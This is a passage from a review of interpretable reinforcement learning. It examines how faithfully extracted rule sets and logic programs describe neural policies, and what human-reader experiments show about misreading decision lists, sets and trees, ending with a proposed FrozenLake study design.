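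The test environment was a corridor with three doors, where the agent can turn left or right, move forward, or open and close a door. In 26 of 32 training runs the network learned to reach the end, and 25 of those networks became logic programs that did so in the fewest possible steps. The conversion failed for the other network because it discarded the sizes of the weights. One action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one state only the condition with the smallest weight held, and the other two outweighed it, so the network did not choose the action. In the logic program, any one of the three conditions is enough, so the program chose this action and another one at the same time.

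The successful programs must give exactly one action at each step, so every rule has to contain its own exceptions. A reader can therefore understand each rule on its own, but only for states that occur in this corridor. For example, one rule moves the agent forward whenever there is a wall in the top right corner of its view, which would make little sense elsewhere.

Dependence between rules also makes them harder to edit. In one variation of the task, the agent had to use the door action on the goal instead of walking into it. Baugh and colleagues added a rule for this, but also had to add a condition to the rule for moving forward. The edited program solved the new task without further training, while an ordinary network trained on the old task failed.

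For tasks where the agent may need to act randomly, the conversion produces a program with probabilities. In blackjack, Baugh and colleagues compared each policy's most likely action with a textbook solution. The network differed from the textbook in 20.7% of states before conversion, and the converted program differed in 27.9%, so the conversion must have changed the most likely action in at least 7% of states. The average result per game fell from −0.068 to −0.099. An ordinary neural network differed from the textbook in 15.9% of states but did slightly better than the textbook solution, at −0.045 against −0.050, so differing from the textbook was not always harmful.

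An average return can also hide complete failures. In Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a hotel, the simplified networks failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions. Finding those positions requires testing them one by one.

### Rules that beat the policy they describe

A description can earn a higher return than the policy it describes, in which case the two must act differently in some states. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) uses such differences to find weaknesses in trained agents. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts positive rules for actions the agent takes and negative rules for actions it avoids. It keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and match at least 1% of cases. These rules describe only part of the policy and can leave many states uncovered.

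LEGIBLE then extends each rule by symmetry. In Pac-Man, one agent had learned not to go north if there was a wall and no food to the north. The method turns this into four rules, one for each direction, and enforces them while the agent plays. If the return rises significantly, the agent had not learned the rule in all four directions.

Enforcement uses its own inference procedure. If the matching positive rules all give the same action, the agent takes it. If they disagree, or none match, the agent rules out the actions that matching negative rules forbid and takes the remaining action it estimates to be best. A negative rule therefore has no effect when the matching positive rules agree, even if they agree on the action it forbids.

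Across six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the extended rule sets raised the return significantly, while random interference did so at most 2% of the time. Tappler and colleagues then combined sets that helped:

| Task | Original agent | Trained twice as long | With enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, original size | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Highway driving, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
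| Driving through an intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The paper reports a maximum gain of 274%, although its averages for the fast highway imply 303%. In either case, the gains are evidence that following the extended rules helps, but also that the rules don't describe the agent accurately, since enforcing a rule that the agent already followed would change nothing. McCarthy and colleagues similarly suggest enforcing their lava rule, which the agent broke in about 1% of cases. This might make the agent safer, but the rule does not mean that the agent never steps into lava.

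The same distinction matters for the medical rule sets. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved them to agree with the networks, but the accuracies they report appear to compare the rules with the patients' actual diagnoses. On breast cancer patients with unusual measurements, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the short rules 92.5%. With only two possible answers, the two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so they disagree on between 16.6% and 31.6% of these patients.

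For typical diabetes patients, the accuracies of 74.9% and 72.4% are much closer, but the rules and the network could still agree on anywhere from 47% to 98% of diagnoses. These accuracies support the conclusion that a few rules can diagnose about as well as the network, but not Kodavanti and colleagues' conclusion that a few rules can capture the network's behaviour without significant loss of information.

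A further experiment suggests that rules can become worse at the task when they agree with the network over more of the input space. When Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules on randomly generated patients instead of real ones, accuracy on typical heart patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They suggest that the rules had copied the network's mistakes in regions where it had seen little data.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a simple linear model that imitated a neural network's house price predictions about equally well on ordinary data and on high-income areas. The linear model predicted actual prices less accurately than the network on the ordinary data, but more accurately in the high-income areas.

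### From rules to words

All these experiments compare rules with a network or a task. None compares a plain-language text with the interacting rules it is supposed to describe. The errors in the diabetes text came to light only when it was compared with the printed rules, and Shahrzad and colleagues did not report making that comparison.

Terra and colleagues come closest, because they test sentences. But their program writes the sentences from recordings of the network, and they compare the result with the network's actions, so their test cannot separate the two losses. If a set of rules agrees with a network in 95% of states, and a text agrees with the rules in 90%, the text could agree with the network in anywhere from 85% to 95% of states, depending on how much the errors overlap.

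Terra and colleagues also tried three large language models for writing the sentences. The models left out some of the information and made errors in the rest, so the researchers used a fixed template instead. They give no figures for these errors.

Their test also settles conflicts that a reader would have to settle alone. For cart-pole balancing, an average of 3.8 conditions appeared under more than one action. The test chooses between the actions by adding up weights, which few readers would do in their heads.

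To measure the second loss, one would treat the original rule set as π and the text as d, then apply the same three measures. The FrozenLake list shows why such a test should include the inference procedure. Suppose someone translates each of its four rules into an accurate sentence but doesn't mention that the first matching rule decides. In four of the eleven cells, two sentences apply and give different actions. If a reader picks between them at random, the text agrees with the policy on average in 82% of all cells and 75% of the visited ones. An agent that follows the text this way from the top left corner reaches the goal one time in four. Checking each sentence against its rule would reveal no mistakes, but adding "follow the first sentence that applies" would correct the text completely.

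## What experiments with human readers show

People reading a decision list often miss that each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), participants studied learned decision lists and decision sets and described in writing when a model predicts a given class. For both formats, they most often wrote a collection of possible conditions without connecting them, which suits a decision set but is wrong for a decision list.

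### Lists read as if they were sets

People described decision sets three times as accurately as decision lists, using 74% fewer words and 71% less time. They also answered multiple-choice questions about the boundaries between classes 17% more accurately and 22% faster with decision sets.

The format may not explain all of the difference. The lists and sets came from different learning algorithms, and the sets had up to 62% fewer rules. A shorter model takes fewer words to describe in any format. The two models that Lakkaraju and colleagues print, both learned from the same medical data, are closer in size. Each has seven lines, and the set has more conditions than the list (18 against 10). But their predictions differ: the list predicts depression for nearly everyone at risk of it, while the corresponding rule in the set also requires past depression. Presenting the same model in both formats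 would be a cleaner test.

This objection applies less to the finding that people leave out the "else", because that finding concerns only what they did with the lists. Still, the task was harder with a list. A reader can predict a single case by starting at the top and stopping at the first match, but describing a whole class requires finding every rule for that class and allowing for all the rules above each one. For a policy, predicting a case means working out what the agent does now, while describing a class means working out all the situations in which it turns left, for example.

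Lakkaraju and colleagues write that people can read the rules in a decision set one at a time, but this isn't quite true of the set they print, because some of its rules overlap. For example, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body-mass value of 0.3 matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes. The prediction then comes from whichever rule scored better on the training data, and the printed rules don't include the scores. In their experiments, between 14% and 22% of cases needed either this tie-break or the default. The learning algorithm penalises overlap, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

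*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports that people answered questions faster and more accurately with multi-value rule sets than with other rule-based models. The multi-value rule sets were also smaller and used fewer features, so it is hard to tell whether their format or their size helped.

### Trees, tables and a control policy

Even readers who know how "else" works can lose track of it. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani tested 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning and were familiar with programming. The students answered five questions about a decision tree and five about a rule list printed as an if-then-else program. Both models imitated a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that predicts diabetes risk.

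One question required the students to see that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. 65% got it right, against 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Over all five questions, the students were more accurate with the tree, although the tree, with 31 nodes, was much larger than the list. Someone reading a list has to remember which earlier rules have failed, rather than just following one path as in a tree.

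Bastani and colleagues adapted the questions to each model. One asked about patients over 50 for the tree and over 53 for the list. The exact difference between the two models is therefore uncertain, though the poor result on the arthritis question fits what Lakkaraju and colleagues found.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether a correct reading of each model would give the right answer about the forest. For the four questions they could check, a correct reading of the tree was right every time, but a correct reading of the list was wrong once because the list imitated the forest less faithfully.

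The same students then compared two descriptions of a cart-pole policy, a tree with 15 nodes and a decision set made with Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm. One question was whether the action depends on the cart's position, which in theory it should not. A reader has to look at the whole policy to answer this. A majority answered every question correctly, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. But the study had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

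The best format seems to depend on the question, and it is not always a tree. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and lists of rules on credit scoring, and people did best with the tables, according to a review by Yuan and colleagues and an earlier one by researchers at Harvard. A decision table gives each combination of conditions its own entry, so a reader can look up a case without working through exceptions. But Yuan and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which Vessey and Weber found structured text better than trees or tables for identifying the conditions that lead to an action.

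### What slows readers down

Two series of experiments by the Harvard group varied one property of a decision set at a time. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), participants read rules describing an imaginary alien's food preferences and a few facts about the alien's situation, then judged whether a recommended meal fitted the rules. A second version used medicines instead of meals. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants could not rely on what they already knew.

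A year later, Lage, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with two more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). In one task, participants worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right.

Both teams recruited people online and excluded those who failed the practice questions. The 2018 analysis kept 452 of 600 people, and the 2019 analysis kept 367 of 900. This table gives the estimated extra seconds per question, counting only correct answers:

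| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
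| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

An intermediate concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Intermediate concepts and naming both had statistically reliable effects in all four columns, but repetition had a reliable effect only for meals in the first study. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the peer-reviewed account of the second series, ranks concepts first, model size second and repetition last.

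Because repetition had a small effect, they conclude that researchers may have paid too much attention to keeping rules from overlapping. But repetition and overlap are different. The warehouse robot's two rules share no feature, yet both can match at once and disagree. Two rules for "battery below 20%" and "battery at 20% or more" repeat a feature but can never both match. The experiments varied how many lines a reader had to scan but not how often matching rules disagreed, so they don't show that conflicts between rules are easy to handle.

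The figures show how much longer competent readers take, but they are little help in estimating how often people misread rules. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy in the second study, but the researchers had already excluded 59% of the recruits. Many of those were probably rushing to get paid, as the researchers suggest, but some may have tried and misunderstood.

The question about changing a fact was the hardest. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer it than to find a recommendation, depending on the experiment, and made more mistakes. Someone who wants to know what a policy would do in a slightly different state has to answer the same sort of question.

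### When a name helps

Narayanan and colleagues expected names for combinations of conditions to save time, but people worked faster with the combinations written out in full. This seems to contradict the advice to name combinations that recur, though the way the researchers set up the comparison may partly explain the result.

Each named concept needed a line for its definition, so an average of three concepts gave participants three more lines to read. At the rates in the table, those lines would account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 seconds that naming added in the first study, but only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 seconds it added in the second. Looking up definitions therefore probably takes time beyond that needed to read the extra lines.

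Readers also had little chance to benefit from the names. In the second study, each name appeared only twice in the rules, and the next question was about a different alien with different rules. Some names were arbitrary too. In one example from the first study, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing. Readers can't guess this definition, and the word's ordinary meaning may distract them.

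The combination "non-diabetic smoker" in the heart-failure rules is a better case for a name, because it recurs often and readers don't need to look up the phrase. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmid and colleagues (2016), in which people sometimes worked through a logic program faster when it used intermediate concepts they recognised. The advice to name combinations should therefore be narrower. A combination that occurs only two or three times, or has no familiar name, is probably better written out, and both conditions apply to Jiang and Luo's pred1.

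### Lining up the conditions

Changing the layout can save readers more time than removing several rules. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, 338 participants read 18 rules about eight features in one of four layouts. With ordinary text, they took about 40 seconds per question. Putting each feature in its own column saved 18 seconds when people predicted an outcome from given features, and 7 seconds when they described what an outcome had in common. Replacing the text in the columns with small graphics saved another 1 second on the first task and 4 seconds on the second. Accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points.

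The rules originally predicted diabetes from features such as age and body mass. In a pilot, people could guess the answers without paying much attention to the rules, so Yuan and colleagues renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease. Experts asked to check a policy may likewise get the right answer from their medical knowledge rather than from the rules.

The questions specified how to combine the rules, by asking for the most common prediction among those that matched. The experiment therefore measured how fast people can find and count rules, but did not test whether they would have chosen the right inference procedure themselves. Columns should also help readers find conflicting rules about the same feature. They would help less with the warehouse robot's rules, because the battery and parcel conditions would be in different columns.

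### Measuring readability without people

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that a computer can take without human participants, because studies with people are slow and expensive. The time a policy needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of working out a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

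Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks and video games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose branches test weighted sums of features, and smaller neural networks. Fast library code can hide differences in complexity, so the researchers translated the policies into plain Python programs that perform one operation at a time.

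Trees were easier to read than neural networks by the first measure, as earlier studies of people had also found. By the second, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and reward on every task. A small neural network did best on a spacecraft-landing task, and a tree did best on Pong. On the landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward.

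These comparisons involved no new human readers and no rule lists or decision sets. For a decision list, the first measure would probably behave much like the explanation size that Yu and colleagues use, because the program also checks every rule down to the one that fires. The second measure would be less reliable, because people read Bastani and colleagues' tree more accurately than their rule list, even though the tree was much larger. Naming may also affect programs and people differently, since storing an intermediate result can make a program faster, but named concepts slowed readers down.

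Neither measure registers how the parts of a policy interact. Swapping the warehouse robot's two rules changes what the robot does but not the size of the program. Kohler and colleagues print another example, a linear policy for Mountain Car. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, it calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- Push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
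- Coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

This program is short and fast, so it would do well on both measures. But a reader can't tell when the car coasts from the coasting formula alone, and has to compare all three formulas. Near the valley floor, at p = −0.5, the score for coasting becomes positive at a velocity of about 0.023, but it exceeds the score for pushing right only at about 0.067, close to the maximum of 0.07.

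Asking people for their opinions is also easier than testing them. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, ratings of difficulty mostly followed response times, although people who finished faster also earned more per hour, which may have influenced what they liked. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a study in which participants rated the usefulness and interpretability of a model of radiotherapy risk presented as raw rules, a radar chart or a list of contributing factors. Such ratings can't reveal a misreading that the reader is unaware of. For example, the expert who translated the diabetes rules judged the policy meaningful after getting all six rules wrong.

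### A test of single rules

None of these experiments shows people one rule from an interacting set and asks what the policy will do. The results on rule lists suggest that many people would take the rule at its word, but the participants in those studies had the whole list in front of them. The four-rule FrozenLake list would be a good starting point for a direct test, because its stated and effective conditions are easy to count:

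| Rule | Ice cells that match | Cells where the agent does what the rule says |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Column 2, rows 0 to 2: go down | 3 | 3 |
| 2. Row 2 or 3: go right | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Column 0: go down | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Row 0: go left | 4 | 2 |

Someone who trusted each rule by itself would be right in 11 of these 15 cases, or 73%. A test that picked cells at random would therefore make reading the rules this way look fairly safe. Half the questions should be about the four cases where the rule and the agent disagree.

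Four groups of people would answer the same questions about what the agent does in a given cell, with "cannot tell" as one of the options:

- The first group sees only one rule.
- The second sees all four rules but not how they combine.
- The third sees all four and the instruction that the first matching rule decides.
- The fourth sees rules with their exceptions written in, such as "IF the row is 2 or 3, except in column 2 of row 2, THEN go right".

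In the first group, "cannot tell" is always the right answer, so any other answer shows that the reader mistook the rule for a complete description. The second group tests whether people notice a conflict when they can see both rules, and the third tests whether one sentence about the inference procedure is enough for them to resolve it. The third and fourth groups read the same policy in two formats, so a difference between their answers can't come from a difference in the models, as it could in the study by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

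Each group should also read a list of the same length whose rules never match the same cell. If people make as many mistakes with that list, the cause is the number of rules, not the overlap. The analysis should include people who fail the practice questions, at least as a separate result, because they may misread rules most often.

The test would need about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between 65% and 91% on Bastani and colleagues' arthritis question, at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference half that size, it would need about 120 per group. The same design would work for policies that follow the strongest rule or take a vote, where a reader also needs the rules' strengths or weights to work out the action.
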